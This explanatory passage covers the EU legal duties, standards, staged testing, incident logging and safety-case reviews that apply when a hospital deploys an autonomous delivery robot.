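The European Union's main law on what makers must tell users is the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It covers most powered assemblies with moving parts, which would normally include a delivery robot. The maker's instructions must describe the intended use, foreseeable misuse, the remaining risks, any training operators need and the precautions users must take. They must also explain how to free a blocked machine safely. Sales literature may not contradict the instructions on health and safety.

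Several provisions make the robot easier to check:

- Users must be able to test the safety functions, where applicable, and the maker must supply any special equipment they need to do so.
- The robot must identify its safety-related software at all times in an easily accessible form, and record changes to it.
- A robot with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" must stay within its defined task and movement space. Where relevant, it must also tell operators in a comprehensible way what it is going to do and why.

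The last provision comes close to a legal requirement for predictability. It clearly applies to a robot that keeps learning in use, but makers may dispute whether it applies to a network that stopped learning before it was sold.

The regulation doesn't explicitly require the instructions to give a failure rate or the number of trials behind it. The maker has to keep technical documentation for the authorities, but has no general duty to show it to customers. The robot must also keep a record of its safety software versions for five years and of its safety-related decisions for one year, but only so that the maker can demonstrate compliance if an authority asks. A hospital that wants trial results, or data to investigate its own incidents, should therefore write access to them into the purchase contract. The CE mark is the maker's declaration that the robot complies. For machinery outside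 certain listed categories, the maker carries out the assessment itself, so the mark doesn't always mean that an outside body has examined the robot.

### What the hospital must do

*Article 26* of the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission publishes online, gives deployers of *high-risk* AI systems duties of their own. This category includes AI for certain sensitive purposes and AI used as a safety component in some regulated products. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to exercise it, and monitor the system. If using the system as instructed may still create a risk, they must stop using it and inform the maker or distributor and the authorities. They must report serious incidents immediately and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Employers must tell the affected workers before using the system.

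In July 2026, however, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few articles of the AI Act apply, and Article 26 isn't among them. The Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. According to the amended text in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, these requirements must reflect a set of AI Act provisions that includes Article 13 but not Article 26. Article 13 requires makers to tell deployers what accuracy to expect and which circumstances could reduce it.

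If the Commission keeps to that set, makers will have to tell hospitals more about how well their robots perform, but hospitals won't have matching duties under the AI Act. Hospitals' obligations will come mainly from workplace safety law and national rules. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, cautions in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the practical effect depends on what the Commission writes.

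| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI used for listed sensitive purposes |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in some other regulated products, and the deadline for the new AI requirements for machinery |

The December 2027 date could still matter to the hospital if the robot's fleet software also evaluated the porters' performance, because that use is on the AI Act's list of sensitive purposes and Article 26 would apply to it. For the robot itself, Article 26 is a sensible checklist even where it isn't binding. For example, a ward needs someone with the authority to suspend deliveries, whatever the law requires.

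### Which standards the maker can use

A maker that follows a *harmonised standard* (one the EU has officially recognised) gains a legal presumption that its product meets the requirements the standard covers. Few such standards exist for AI. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) lists only one under the AI Act, on quality management. In August, EUROGIP reported that there was not yet one on AI under the Machinery Regulation.

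In 2025, ISO published new editions of both parts of ISO 10218, its standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 covers its application and work cell, so a factory integrator needs both. Neither part is meant for a delivery robot that moves among hospital visitors.

Deployers of humanoids have less to rely on. A guide for the French trade publication *Robot Magazine* examined five ISO texts relevant to the safety of humanoid and legged robots and found that none had been published, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026). They included ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must balance actively, and a new edition of ISO 13482, for service robots, which was in final approval. The guide also notes that the same humanoid may fall under different standards on a production line and in a service job, so a buyer should define the work before choosing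 the standard.

Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and likewise found that safety standards lagged behind the technology. Most of the studies dealt with physical safety, and fewer with cybersecurity, standards or social effects. A maker may truthfully state that its humanoid meets every applicable standard even if few apply. The hospital should ask for the number and edition of each standard, and for a list of the risks that none of them covers.

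### Checking the claims on site

The workshop participants in the report by Abeywickrama and colleagues wanted tests in controlled or restricted surroundings before wider deployment. For the corridor robot, the hospital could proceed in five steps:

1. *Inspection.* Record the software version, walk the route with the maker's instructions in hand, and measure the robot's braking on every type of floor, including the ramp.
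2. *Acceptance test.* Close the corridor, send the robot towards a moving dummy, press the stop button and stage the problems that the monitor should detect.
3. *Supervised running.* Let the robot carry linen by day while a porter walks beside it.
4. *Widening.* Add visiting hours, then nights, then urgent medicines, with a separate count of failures for each.
5. *Routine use.* Withdraw the porter, but go on counting failures and checking the operating conditions.

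Before each step, the hospital should write down the pass mark and what it will do if the robot falls short. Otherwise, staff who have reorganised their shifts around the robot will be tempted to excuse a poor result.

Supervised running can make a robot look better than it is, because the porter prevents some failures. Suppose one of 236 deliveries fails, and the porter steps in on six others to stop the robot getting stuck. Counting only the failure gives an upper bound of 2% on the failure rate, which passes. Counting the interventions as failures gives seven in 236 and an upper bound of about 5.5%. Some of the six deliveries might have succeeded without help, but nobody can know which, so the hospital should use the higher figure until it has tested the robot without an escort.

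The hospital should also spread the trial over enough days. At 12 a day, 236 deliveries take about three weeks. Night deliveries need a separate trial. If the hospital requires 149 without a failure and makes ten a night, this trial adds 15 nights.

Once the robot is in routine use, an *incident log* lets the hospital check the safety case against what happens on the ward. Each entry should give the time, place, conditions and software version, and name the claim that the incident affects. One late tray adds to the count of late deliveries but may not disprove the 2% claim, whereas a single contact with a patient while the robot is moving either disproves the contact claim or shows that one of its assumptions failed. Deliveries should then stop until somebody finds out which. The hospital also needs to log near misses, such as passing someone at 0.55 metres, and how often the robot met each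 difficult situation, so that it can calculate a failure rate for each situation.

### What a change invalidates

When the robot or the ward changes, the hospital has to work out which claims depended on what changed. This is much quicker if developers have kept each requirement traceable through design and verification to the finished robot, as the white paper on hazardous places recommends.

| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that may still hold |
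|---|---|---|
| Retrained navigation network | Delivery trials, margin tests, thresholds of monitors that use the network's internal values | Stopping-distance proof, if the filter, brakes and person detection are unchanged |
| New safety filter or slower control cycle | The proof or its timing assumption, delivery trials | Braking measurements |
| New gripper on a robot with an arm | Limits on objects and weight, the space the arm needs, trials of handling | Tests of the lights and doors on the route |
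| New floor plan | Map, delivery trials on affected routes, monitor tests | The proof, if its assumptions hold on the new route |

Small changes to a robot can have indirect effects. Suppose the hospital mounts a 20-kilogram arm on its 60-kilogram robot. If the brakes exert the same force as before, the extra weight reduces its deceleration from 1 to 0.75 metres per second squared, and the clearance it needs from a walking person rises from 2.51 to 3.26 metres. Someone who tested only whether the arm could lift boxes would miss this.

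The arm could also change the hospital's legal position. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a *substantial modification* is one that the maker did not foresee or plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that requires certain further protective measures. These include guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, and measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. An organisation that makes such a modification takes on the maker's obligations, including assessing the robot and declaring that it complies. If the 20-kilogram arm makes the robot likely to tip over and the hospital has to add a wider base, the hospital may take on those obligations.

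The legal test misses some changes that matter for prediction. A software update the maker planned is not a substantial modification, even if it alters every route the robot takes. A new glass door isn't a modification of the robot. The hospital therefore needs its own rule for renewing approval, based on the claims in its safety case.

Frequent updates can make it impractical to renew the evidence each time. If renewal takes three weeks and an update arrives every four, the hospital will have a current safety case for only one week in four. It can ask the maker to combine updates, to separate security fixes from changes in behaviour, or to let it keep the old version while it tests the new one on one robot. Delaying a security fix is also risky, so the contract should state who decides whether to delay one.

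### Do safety cases encourage wishful thinking?

People who write a safety case set out to show that a robot is safe, which may make them worse at finding out whether it is. Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, raised this objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that analysts should try to show that a system is unsafe, because people tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. She also noted that most of the literature explained how to write safety cases but included no tests of whether they worked.

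The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case should have revealed the danger but had become a paperwork exercise, partly because the people involved assumed that a type of aircraft that had been in service for some 30 years was safe anyway. A hospital could easily make the same assumption about a robot that has run for a year without hurting anyone.

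Defenders of written safety arguments can reply that a hospital relies on some argument whenever it switches the robot on, and that writing it down lets other people challenge it. This reply is convincing only if someone does. Volunteers who judged robot specifications for a simulated game tended to approve faulty ones, and a ward manager who wants to start using the robot soon has more reason to approve than they did.

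The hospital can therefore ask a reviewer with no stake in the purchase to look for ways each claim could be false. It can also test the reviewer by planting errors in the case. Suppose the reviewer finds three of five planted errors and six genuine ones. If the two kinds are equally hard to find, the case originally contained about ten genuine errors, and about four remain. Five planted errors give only a rough estimate, but finding only one of them would be a clear sign that the review isn't working.

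The paperwork objection is partly about size, and a delivery robot doesn't need a document as long as a nuclear plant's. The table for the corridor robot fits on one page. Templates save effort, and Abeywickrama and colleagues hope that standard examples will help industries develop cases more efficiently. But a hospital that copies a template may also copy its assumptions about floors, visitors and lifts. If nobody has revised the case after a year of entries in the incident log, either the robot has behaved exactly as expected or nobody is comparing the log with the case.
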